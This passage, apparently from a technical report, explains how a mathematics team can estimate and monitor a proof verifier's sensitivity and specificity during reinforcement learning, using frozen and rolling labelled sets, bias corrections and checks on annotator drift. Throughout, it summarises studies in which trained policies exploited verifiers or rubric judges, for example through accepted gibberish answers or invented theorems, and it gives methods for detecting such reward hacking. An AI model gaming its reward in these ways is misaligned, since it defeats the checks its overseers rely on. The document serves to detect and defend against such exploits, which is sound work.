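Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

In March the verifier accepted 192 of 300 proofs, so p was 0.64. The formula gives (0.64 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.60, which matches the mathematicians' finding that 180 of the 300 were correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction because it can remain valid when the policy improves. The share of correct outputs may change as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, if the policy reaches 90% correct proofs and the verifier's error rates haven't changed since March, the acceptance rate will be 0.835, and the formula will give exactly 0.90 using the March error rates.

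Other ways of using the same labels fail in this situation. In March, 84% of accepted proofs and 17% of rejected ones were correct. Applying those percentages to the new verdicts would give an estimate of only 73%, because the percentages depend on how many proofs were correct in March. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, three alternative estimators were biased in this way when the labelled set and the new outputs had different shares of correct answers, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

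For a verifier like the team's, the formula saves expert labour only if the team reuses old labels. If mathematicians label 300 proofs from the current policy, counting the correct ones gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Using those labels to correct the verifier's acceptance rate gives a wider margin, about 6.3 points, even if the verifier scores an unlimited number of proofs. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit on human preference data from Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

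Reusing a frozen set assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Fiedler used the MMLU-Pro questions described earlier to test what happens when two models share one set of error rates. The table gives the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
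|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges made it look worse. Correcting their verdicts with shared error rates made the mistake larger, and the wrong conclusion looked certain because the 95% intervals lay entirely below zero.

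When the correction uses the same specificity and J for both models, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was about 0.38, so the raw difference of −0.127 became about −0.33. Dividing by J is right if the raw difference reflects real accuracy, because an imperfect verifier compresses real differences. But here the raw difference came from the judge treating the two models' answers differently, and the division magnified it.

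More generally, when a change in error rates moves the acceptance rate, the corrected estimate moves by the same amount divided by J. This multiplies the shift by about 1.5 when J is 0.65, 2.6 when it is 0.38 and 11 when it is 0.09. In the June example, where the policy began to skip steps, the acceptance rate would rise from 64% to 76% even though the true share of correct proofs was still 60%. Correcting it with the March error rates gives 78%, which increases the false gain from 12 points to 18.

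Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes this bias but may make the estimates too imprecise. In biology, the separate correction for Mistral Large had a 95% interval from −0.635 to +0.528. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the result. In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, with estimates of +0.149 and +0.137. It also needs new labels for every model, so it loses the advantage of reuse.

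Lee and colleagues show that reuse works under a stated condition, and Fiedler shows that the condition can fail badly between two unrelated models, so the results are mathematically compatible. Lee and colleagues designed their simulation of a changing policy to satisfy the condition. Their test on real data split each model's labelled comparisons at random, so the labelled examples and the new ones came from the same source. Neither work follows one policy through training.

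The mathematics team can most easily justify reusing its frozen set when the verifier only evaluates the policy and has played no part in training it. If the verifier supplies the reward, training favours whatever wrong proofs the verifier accepts, so the team has reason to expect the verifier's specificity to fall.

### Frozen verifiers that kept working

This decline does not always happen, even when the verifier is the reward. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out reasoning. The verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, with no late collapse. It had also done well on the stored answers, with a precision of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.78, so in this case the static results were consistent with its performance in training.

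The static test still poorly predicted which verifiers a policy could exploit. General-verifier had the same precision as xVerify-3B-Ia and a higher sensitivity of 0.86. When Huang and colleagues gave both verifiers deliberately worthless answers, general-verifier accepted up to 28.5% of them, depending on the type, while xVerify-3B-Ia accepted at most 1.1% in the main categories.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger contrary evidence in *Unlocking the Critic*. They used a critic, a network that learns during reinforcement learning to predict whether an answer will be correct. After 800 steps of ordinary training, they froze it, calibrated it once on 512 answers from the starting policy, and made its accept-or-reject verdict the only reward. The frozen reward remained usable as the policy changed. Over roughly 300 further steps, the policy did as well on held-out mathematics problems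 as one trained with true correctness labels.

The critic's success depended on how Li and colleagues turned its score into a reward. The raw score favoured short answers even when correctness was the same, and a policy trained on it stopped reasoning. When they corrected the score for length but kept it continuous, the policy at first did better than the one trained on true labels, then lost the gain. The accept-or-reject version kept working because raising an answer's score above the cutoff brought no extra reward.

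This is good evidence that a frozen verifier can last, at least for a few hundred steps on problems like these, but much weaker evidence for relying on a frozen set. The critic separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.94 for an early policy and 0.96 for a later one. Both policies came from before the freeze, so neither had trained against the frozen critic. Its 93.4% agreement with the true labels came from the calibration sample itself. The new policy's accuracy on problems with known solutions showed that the reward still worked, but the critic's results on the 512 stored answers would have been the same if the policy had learned to exploit the critic.

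### Warning signs to check

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that researchers validate a verifier by checking its agreement with a fixed reference, measuring the performance of the policy it trains, or searching for inputs that it scores wrongly. A frozen set provides the first kind of evidence, so a team should look for warning signs in the other two.

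The easiest sign to monitor is an acceptance rate that rises without a matching improvement elsewhere. The mathematics team could regularly give the policy problems with known numerical answers, which a simple program can check. If the verifier accepts many more proofs but the policy solves no more of these problems, the team should suspect the verifier. This evidence is indirect, since a policy might improve at writing proofs without getting better at finding numerical answers. After a sudden jump in reward, like the one at iteration 450, the team should also read the outputs before continuing training.

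A second verifier, built independently, can give another early warning. The team runs both verifiers on the frozen proofs and on current ones, and checks whether they disagree more often on the current ones. A large increase means at least one of them makes more mistakes on the new proofs. Continued agreement is weaker evidence that both still work, because verifiers often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

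The team can also compare the frozen and current proofs by length, problem difficulty and method. If many current proofs are twice as long as anything in the frozen set, the verifier's old error rates are a poor guide to its accuracy on them. Similar proofs don't guarantee that the old rates still apply, since Chen and Pan's policy went wrong while its images still looked typical. The spread of the verifier's scores is also worth tracking, because a verifier that accepts nearly every attempt at most problems gives the policy little to learn from, whether or not those verdicts are right.

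A team can test the verifier without expert labelling by giving it deliberately worthless answers, which are already known to be wrong. If the verifier accepts one, it has a weakness that the policy could find but may not have found. Huang and colleagues tried 13 types of worthless answer on 471 problems. Their untuned small verifier accepted more than 20% of the answers in several categories, but the policy they trained with it never exploited this.

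A team can use these checks to decide when to pay for expert labels, and a modest random sample of recently accepted proofs is often the best place to start. In March, 16% of accepted proofs were wrong, so a mathematician reading 60 of them would expect to find about nine errors. In the June example the figure is 29%, or about 17 errors in 60, which would be unlikely if the March rate still held. The team can't tell from the count alone whether the verifier got worse or the policy wrote more wrong proofs, but either would be a reason to label a larger sample that includes rejected proofs.

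With that larger sample, the team can estimate J on current proofs and compare it with the frozen value. Fiedler recommends reporting both values and their difference with confidence intervals, and treating a clearly nonzero difference as a strong warning against using shared error rates. Reuse can still be unsafe when the interval for the difference includes zero. In mathematics, that interval included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction found a difference between two almost equally accurate models.

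The mathematics team would have the same difficulty, because with 300 labelled proofs from each month, the 95% margin on the change in J is about 0.13. If specificity had fallen by 0.10, the team would probably not detect it, and correcting the June acceptance rate with the March error rates would overstate the share of correct proofs by about 6 percentage points.

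## Drawing and labelling a rolling set from the current policy

Labelling a new sample of June's proofs avoids this error only if the sample represents what the policy now writes and the mathematicians judge it independently of the verifier. Small departures from either condition can change the result.

### From checkpoint to labelled batch

The team first defines the population, meaning all the outputs the batch should represent. For June, this might be every proof the 1 June checkpoint writes for the current training problems, with the sampling settings used in training. If the team instead keeps only the best of several attempts at each problem, it will test the verifier on better proofs than the verifier has to judge during training.

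A computer then picks 300 of these proofs at random. The team may give some kinds of proof, such as very long ones, a higher chance of selection. It must then record each proof's selection probability before anyone reads the proof, because otherwise nobody can correct for the selection afterwards. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a continuous stream of outputs. Each output is randomly selected for human labelling as it arrives, with a probability that can depend on model judges' scores and earlier labels, but not on the label the output is about to receive. This probability never falls below a fixed minimum above zero.

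Their method lets a team check the estimate after every label and stop once it is precise enough. On Chatbot Arena, it took about 870 labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest alternative. A random sample of fixed size needs at most 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width, if the team analyses it only once. The mathematics team buys its labels in monthly batches, so it has little reason to buy the extra labels that continuous checking requires.

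The mathematicians shouldn't see the verifier's verdict before they give their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Workers who weren't shown GPT-4's tags confirmed 40% of them by majority vote, while workers who were shown them confirmed 81–87%. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when measured against labels from workers who had seen its tags. The suggestions didn't make the workers any faster. The effect on mathematicians may be smaller, because they have firmer grounds for a verdict than crowdworkers have on a subjective task, but hiding the verdict has no downside.

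The team also has to decide how many of its 300 readings to use for second readings. Suppose a single reader overlooks the flaw in 6 of March's 120 wrong proofs, and the verifier overlooks the same 6. The team would count 24 false positives among 114 wrong proofs and report a false-positive rate of 21% instead of 25%. The team should therefore have a random subset of the proofs graded twice, as it did for the whole frozen set. Rereading only the proofs where the mathematician and the verifier disagree would favour the verifier, because a second reading could remove disagreements but never add any.

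In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had three experts read each machine-written solution to a mathematics problem. They kept a solution only if all three found it correct, or if at least two located an error within two steps of each other. This gives clean labels for training a verifier, but in a rolling set it would remove the disputed proofs, which are probably the hardest to judge. It would be easier to borrow their guideline that a flawed step doesn't count as an error if the expert could repair it in two or three sentences, which is a clearer rule than "minor omission".

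Finally, the team gives the batch a date and a version number. It stores each proof with the checkpoint, the problem, the sampling settings, the selection probability, the verifier's version and verdict, the guideline's version, and a record of who labelled the proof and when.

### When to draw a new batch

A monthly schedule is easiest to organise, because experts can reserve the time and the budget is predictable. However, the policy may change a lot in one month and hardly at all in the next.

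Drawing a batch after a set amount of training follows the policy more closely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions, using a model judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria, and checked the judge every 25 training iterations. With a weak judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. A team that checked only at the end would have missed the point at which to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues could check this often because they used a panel of three stronger models as their reference, which was much faster than waiting for experts.

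The team can also wait for a sign of drift, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the policy with the criteria in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the policy is to write the same answers without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's. To use it, a team needs written criteria for every problem.

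No single signal detects every failure. Li's main alarm responds only to falling scores, so it would miss a policy that was exploiting the judge. The mathematics team should therefore draw at least one batch a month, plus an extra one after an alarm or a major change in training. It should also record why it drew each batch. Batches drawn after alarms probably come from unusually bad periods, so averaging them with the monthly ones would overstate the verifier's usual error rate.

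### What 300 labels can show

Suppose an error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and their average p̄ = 0.075, the number of labels in each of the two batches is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 434

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. All 434 labels must be for proofs where the error can occur, which for false positives means wrong proofs.

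A related calculation applies when a batch contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n labels without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. The table shows both calculations for batches with March's proportions.

| Error rate | Denominator | Number in 300 proofs | Random proofs needed to get 434 | Upper bound if none are errors |
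|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Wrong proofs | 120 | 1,085 | 2.5% |
| False-negative rate | Correct proofs | 180 | 723 | 1.7% |
| Share of accepted proofs that are wrong | Accepted proofs | 192 | 678 | 1.6% |
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | All proofs | 300 | 434 | 1.0% |

The monthly budget is too small for any of these comparisons. With 120 wrong proofs in each batch, the team would have only about a 31% chance of noticing that the false-positive rate had doubled from 5% to 10%. It could pool four months of random batches to get about 480 wrong proofs, but it would then learn about the change only after several months.

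The verifier's actual false-positive rate in March was 25%, and changes from that level are harder to detect because the count of errors varies more by chance. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% would take about 1,250 wrong proofs per batch. With 120, the rate would have to reach about 42% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That batch size is enough to catch the June example, where the rate reached 55%. If the policy improved until each batch had only 30 wrong proofs, the rate would have to reach about 60% for the same chance of detection.

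The upper bounds are useful for new kinds of failure. If the mathematicians find no accepted proof that cites an invented theorem, up to 1.6% of accepted proofs could still cite one. This bound applies to the day of sampling. If the verifier rewards these citations, training can make them much more common before the next batch.

### Directing labels towards likely errors

Most labels in a random batch go to proofs that the verifier judges correctly. The team can find more errors per label by choosing which proofs to label, but the error rate among the chosen proofs then applies only to those proofs.

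One option is to look at what the verifier has just started to reward. Mahmoud and colleagues took 300 fixed test prompts in each subject and, at every check, found the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited 25 iterations earlier. They then calculated

incorrect-credit rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

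With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with two and four times as many parameters. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

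These percentages are shares of new credits, whereas a false-positive rate would be a share of the criteria that the answers failed to meet. They could rise even if the judge's false-positive rate stayed the same, because the policy could be running out of real improvements. Some credits are also new only by chance, since the policy writes a fresh answer each time. The case that the policy exploited the weak judge is stronger because the panel's reward levelled off while the judge's kept rising, and the HealthBench score fell. The panel can be wrong too, though its agreement with human graders was in the range that graders reach with each other.

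Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the wrong credits by type. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Each type's share hardly changed during training, so in this study early labels would have remained a good guide to the kinds of mistake to look for, even as mistakes became more common. The mathematics team could apply the same idea by giving the policy the same problems each month and labelling the proofs for problems whose verdict has changed from reject to accept.

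Wu and colleagues instead chose mostly solutions on which their verifier gave inconsistent answers. The verifier identifies the first wrong step in a solution, or reports that there is none. They ran it several times on each solution and calculated a consistency score, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. In each round, 80% of the solutions they sent to experts were those with the lowest scores, below 0.25 in the first stage and below 0.5 in the second. They drew the other 20% at random from the high-consistency solutions. They then retrained the verifier on the new labels and used it to choose solutions for the next round.

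The project collected more than 40,000 expert annotations. Wu and colleagues tested the verifier on 2,202 held-out labelled solutions, asking it to decide whether each contained an error without seeing a reference answer. The starting model had an F1 of 75.5, and successive versions of the verifier scored 75.4, 79.0 and 83.1. This shows that the whole process worked, but Wu and colleagues didn't train a comparison verifier on randomly chosen solutions, so it is unclear how much the selection rule contributed.

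Choosing uncertain cases has a serious weakness when the verifier supplies the reward. A policy that has learned to exploit the verifier may write wrong proofs that the verifier accepts every time. These proofs have perfect consistency, so only the random 20% of the batch can reveal them. In a batch of 300, that is 60 proofs, and finding no errors among them would still leave an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. This risk didn't arise for Wu and colleagues, because the solutions in their pool came from other companies' models. The mathematics team would also need different cutoffs, because the consistency score can't fall below 0.5 when there are only two possible verdicts.

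Chen and Pan used drift in the verifier to decide when to request scores from an external panel, and for which images. Their verifier shared weights with the policy. After 250 steps, they saved a locked copy of it, which supplied the reward from then on while the shared version kept changing. The gap between the two versions' scores showed which images the shared version had begun to overrate. The policy made 12 images per prompt, and a controller kept a running average of the squared gaps. When this average was in the top quarter of its recent values, the panel scored the 3 images with the largest positive gaps. This happened on about a quarter of the steps and covered a quarter of the images each time, so the panel scored about 1/16 of all images.

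With this controller, the policy scored 0.602 on GenEval, compared with 0.560 when a separate judge scored every image. Most of that advantage came from changing the self-reward to score each image at several noise levels. With that reward and a fixed schedule at the same 1/16 coverage, the policy scored 0.585. The controller, which also uses the panel's scores to adjust the rewards of similar images, therefore added 0.017 at 1/16 coverage, and it added 0.019 at 1/32. These small gains also appeared in a second image generator.

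The panel is made up of models that can score an image within a training step, which is too fast for mathematicians. A frozen verifier would also show no gap from its own locked copy. The team could instead use disagreement between two independently built verifiers. It might spend 200 labels on a random draw and 100 on directed choices. The random draw would then include about 80 wrong proofs, which would widen the margin of error on the false-positive rate from about 8 points to 9.5.

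### When the experts' standard changes

A rolling set compares labels that people gave at different times, so a change in their standard can look like a change in the verifier. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) includes an example where the change is about as large as in the calculation above. Two researchers marked uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, in two batches on different days. On papers from 2026, one researcher's share of "annoying" labels was 11.5% in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. The other's rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches but was flat within each. The increase may be chance, and annoyance is far more subjective than the validity of a proof. But with only the second researcher's labels, a team could easily have concluded that the papers had got worse.

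An expert's accuracy can also change within a batch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a 200-image labelling session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Shuffling the proofs separately for each mathematician keeps fatigue from mainly affecting the labels for one kind of proof.

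Revising the guideline can have a larger effect. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with unstated parts, annotators' agreement rose from 0.018 to 0.454 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) between the first and third sets as the guidelines improved. The later labels are better but no longer comparable with the earlier ones. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a Nigerian-language corpus in which agreement instead declined from batch to batch.

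Even with the same guideline, experts may judge differently as wrong proofs become rare. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to identify abnormal blood cells, and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals less so. Without feedback there was little or no shift. The effect can be large in visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30–40% as targets became rare. These are quick judgments about images, so the effect on someone checking a proof may be much smaller. As a precaution, the team can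 avoid telling mathematicians during a batch which of their verdicts a colleague overruled.

Blind repeat labelling can reveal a change in standard from any of these causes. The team mixes some previously labelled proofs into the new batch, without marking them, and compares the new labels with the old ones. The same mathematician should label each repeated proof both times, since otherwise a difference between two people could look like a change over time. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses a related design, in which annotators label the same texts before and after a project.

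The direction of label changes matters more than their number. Zamaraeva and colleagues hid 80 repeats among later items, and the two researchers gave the same label to 76% and 84% of them. The researcher whose rate had risen changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. That fits a shift in standard. But a shift of 4.4 points would produce only three or four such changes in 80 items, so the repeats could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

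The mathematics team can learn more from fewer repeats by choosing proofs near the boundary. It might include 30 repeats in each batch, half of them with the middle grade, which would take up a tenth of its readings. If labels were equally likely to change in either direction, six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. If six changes do all go the same way, the mathematicians should regrade a larger sample of the old proofs before the team attributes a change in J to the verifier or the policy.

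## Correcting the selection bias of rolling sets

Even when the mathematicians' standard doesn't change, the selection of proofs in a rolling set can make its results misleading. The policy may write more correct proofs than it used to, or stop using an old trick. The team may label accepted proofs more often than rejected ones, or keep a proof because a verifier got it wrong. Each of these distorts the results differently, and weighting, the standard correction, helps with only some of them.

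### When the policy writes more correct proofs

Suppose the team adopts a better verifier, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, just as it moves training to harder problems. At first 30% of the policy's proofs are correct, and the verifier agrees with the mathematicians on 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 84.5% of them. Some months later 80% of the proofs are correct, but the wrong ones have become harder to catch and specificity has fallen to 0.50. Agreement is now 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86%. It has risen because the verifier is more accurate on correct proofs and the policy now writes more of them, which hides the fall in specificity.

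Several other common summaries improve too.

| | Early batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proofs that are correct | 30% | 80% |
| Agreement with the mathematicians | 84.5% | 86% |
| Share of accepted proofs that are correct | 67% | 88% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, does fall here, from 0.67 to 0.51, but it can also fall when the verifier hasn't changed. With sensitivity fixed at 0.95 and specificity at 0.80, kappa drops from 0.75 to 0.55 as the share of correct proofs rises from 80% to 95%. Collot and colleagues advise against using kappa to choose judges, partly for this reason.

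Rising correctness and falling specificity may well occur together. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge the solutions. In the result described earlier, which comes from this study, Qwen2.5-72B's specificity as a judge fell from 0.68 on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B to 0.17 on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Across the study, sensitivity was mostly high and rose a little as the solvers got stronger. They measured specificity only on problems where every solver had produced at least one wrong solution, so the decline doesn't come from comparing different problems. Weak models' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, which judges detected, while strong models' wrong solutions followed consistently from an early mistake.

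A judge can also have high agreement while barely separating right answers from wrong ones. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but about 81% of those answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. Even under idealized assumptions, estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with this judge would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model needed fewer labels than direct checking.

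The remedy is to report sensitivity and specificity separately for every batch, with the number of proofs used to calculate each. If the later batch has 300 proofs and only 60 are wrong, the 95% margin on specificity is about 13 points. A drop from 0.80 to 0.50 would be obvious, but a drop to 0.70 might not be.

Even these two rates depend on the mix of proofs within each class. Suppose the verifier accepts 98% of correct proofs of easy problems and 80% of correct proofs of hard ones. If easy problems supply 80% of the correct proofs in one batch and 40% in the next, sensitivity falls from 0.94 to 0.87 even though neither acceptance rate has changed. The team can check for this by calculating sensitivity separately for easy and hard problems and averaging the two with the same 80:20 weights for both batches. The adjusted sensitivity stays at 0.94, so the drop came entirely from the change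 in mix. To estimate the verifier's current error rate, however, the team should use the current mix.

It makes sense to group correct proofs by problem difficulty, because verifiers reject more of them on hard problems. But Zhou and colleagues found no such trend for wrong solutions, so grouping by difficulty may not explain a fall in specificity. Grouping wrong solutions by type of error is more likely to help.

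### When the policy stops using an old trick

Suppose the policy once learned that the verifier accepted proofs citing an invented theorem. The team fixed the verifier, the trick stopped earning rewards, and now only 0.1% of proofs use it. The probability that a random batch of 300 contains none of these proofs is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If a new verifier accepts them again, the team will probably approve it without testing it on any of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the team would need to label about 3,000 proofs, which would take ten months.

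A rare trick can still do harm once a verifier rewards it. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on worked solutions, only 1.2% of which exploited the grader. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the models began exploiting the grader and their true performance collapsed. The other four did so rarely or never, so such tricks don't always spread. But a team that waits for the next monthly batch may not notice the exploit until performance has already collapsed.

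Reweighting the batch can't solve this problem, because a weight only changes how much a labelled proof counts. If the batch contains no proofs with invented theorems, there is nothing to weight. A large enough random sample would include some, since the policy still writes them occasionally. But no sample of current outputs can include a kind of proof that the policy no longer writes.

The same limit applies if the team excludes some current outputs from labelling. Choi and colleagues calculate what labels can establish without assumptions about the unlabelled part. Suppose the mathematicians never read the longest 20% of proofs, and 75% of the rest are correct. The overall share of correct proofs could then be anywhere from 60% (0.80 × 0.75), if every long proof is wrong, to 80%, if every long proof is correct. More labels for the shorter proofs would not narrow this range.

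The team therefore has to add proofs from elsewhere. The best place to start is an archive of proofs from earlier batches. These already have labels, so testing the new verifier on them takes no expert time. If the verifier accepts half of the proofs that cite invented theorems, testing it on five such proofs from the archive gives a 97% chance of catching at least one wrong acceptance.

Saved checkpoints of the policy can provide more examples by writing new proofs in the old style, though the mathematicians would have to label them. Other models' proofs may reveal weaknesses that the team's policy hasn't yet found. Collot and colleagues recommend including several models' responses in a labelled set, since a judge may be biased for or against a particular model.

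The team can also construct test cases. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) used fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program generates many deceptive or malformed inputs. Ray started from tasks with known answers and altered the responses in specific ways, such as giving two contradictory final answers. A suspect verifier and a stricter one judged the same responses, and the cases that only the suspect verifier accepted pointed to possible bugs. On arithmetic tasks, the suspect verifier accepted 83% of the wrong responses and the strict one accepted none. Ray had planted bugs in the suspect verifier, so the result shows that the method can find bugs but not how common they are.

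A test of existing software is more informative. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the team wants to be. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, which checks the format of commands to other software, rejected all 80 wrong cases, but it failed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognize a wrong command. A team should record how many test cases a verifier could read as well as how many it rejected.

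The team could delete a necessary step from a correct proof or reverse an inequality. A mathematician should confirm that the altered proof is wrong, since a reader might easily supply the missing step. Stricter automatic checks are not a safe substitute. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programs that passed a coding benchmark's original tests but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half were wrong.

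Exploits that the policy discovered are a good starting point for constructed cases. Huang and colleagues started with two types of worthless answer that had appeared in training, single symbols and gibberish, and then added others. The team also needs to search for exploits again whenever it changes the verifier. In one project described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers fine-tuned judges to reject exploits they had already found. False positives during training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all the collapses that false positives had caused. A new search then found inputs that the fine-tuned judges still accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

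Archived and constructed proofs show whether a verifier has a particular weakness, but not how often it errs on the current policy's outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that false-acceptance rates must be measured on the generator's own errors, because a verifier may reliably reject random errors and still miss those its generator tends to make. The team should therefore report results on archived and constructed proofs separately from those on the random batch. If the verifier accepts 30 of 120 wrong proofs in the random batch (25%) and 30 of 50 wrong proofs among the additions (60%), the combined false-acceptance rate of 35% is too high for the random batch and too low for the additions.

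### When labelling depends on the verdict

A team worried about false acceptances may label every accepted proof and only a few rejected ones. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 proofs, of which 600 are correct. The verifier, again with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, accepts 650 of them. The mathematicians label all 650 and a random 10% of the 350 rejected proofs. An average draw gives the following counts.

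| | All accepted proofs | All rejected proofs | Labelled accepted proofs | Labelled rejected proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 570 | 30 | 570 | 3 |
| Wrong | 80 | 320 | 80 | 32 |

Calculated directly from the labelled proofs, sensitivity is 99.5% (570/573) and specificity is 28.6% (32/112). The verifier seems to accept nearly everything because the team left out 90% of the proofs it rejected.

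The correction is to count each labelled proof by the number of proofs it represents. If proof i had probability πᵢ of selection for labelling, its weight is wᵢ = 1/πᵢ, and

sensitivity = (total weight of correct proofs that the verifier accepted) / (total weight of all correct proofs)

specificity = (total weight of wrong proofs that the verifier rejected) / (total weight of all wrong proofs)

where both totals include only labelled proofs. Here accepted proofs have a weight of 1 and rejected proofs a weight of 10. Sensitivity becomes 570/(570 + 3 × 10) = 95%, and specificity becomes (32 × 10)/(80 + 32 × 10) = 80%. This is inverse-probability weighting. It works because the weighted count of each kind of proof equals its true count on average over repeated draws.

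Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy, which settles whether a patient has cancer, after a positive screening test than after a negative one. A study that includes only patients with biopsies will therefore usually overstate the test's sensitivity and understate its specificity. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains that their method takes the proportions of diseased and healthy patients among those with biopsies, separately for each test result, and applies them to the patients without biopsies who had the same result. In the proof example, 3 of the 35 labelled rejections are correct, so the method would estimate that 27 of the 315 unlabelled rejections are correct, for a total of 30, the same as weighting.

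Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, show how large the correction can be. They reanalysed a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy, and among them sensitivity was 0.79 and specificity 0.80. After correction, sensitivity was 0.29 and specificity 0.97, so a test that had seemed to find most cancers probably missed most of them. The 95% interval for the corrected sensitivity was wide, from 0.13 to 0.45 with Begg and Greenes' method and from 0.18 to 0.55 with weighting.

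Arifin and Yusof also simulated tests with known error rates, where 80% of patients with positive results and 40% of those with negative results had their disease status checked. With a true sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, the uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.75 and 0.82, while both corrections gave almost exactly the true values. The corrections did less well in small samples with few diseased patients. With 200 patients, 10% of them diseased, and a true sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected estimates of sensitivity averaged only 0.83. The mathematics team could have the same problem when it has very few correct or wrong proofs.

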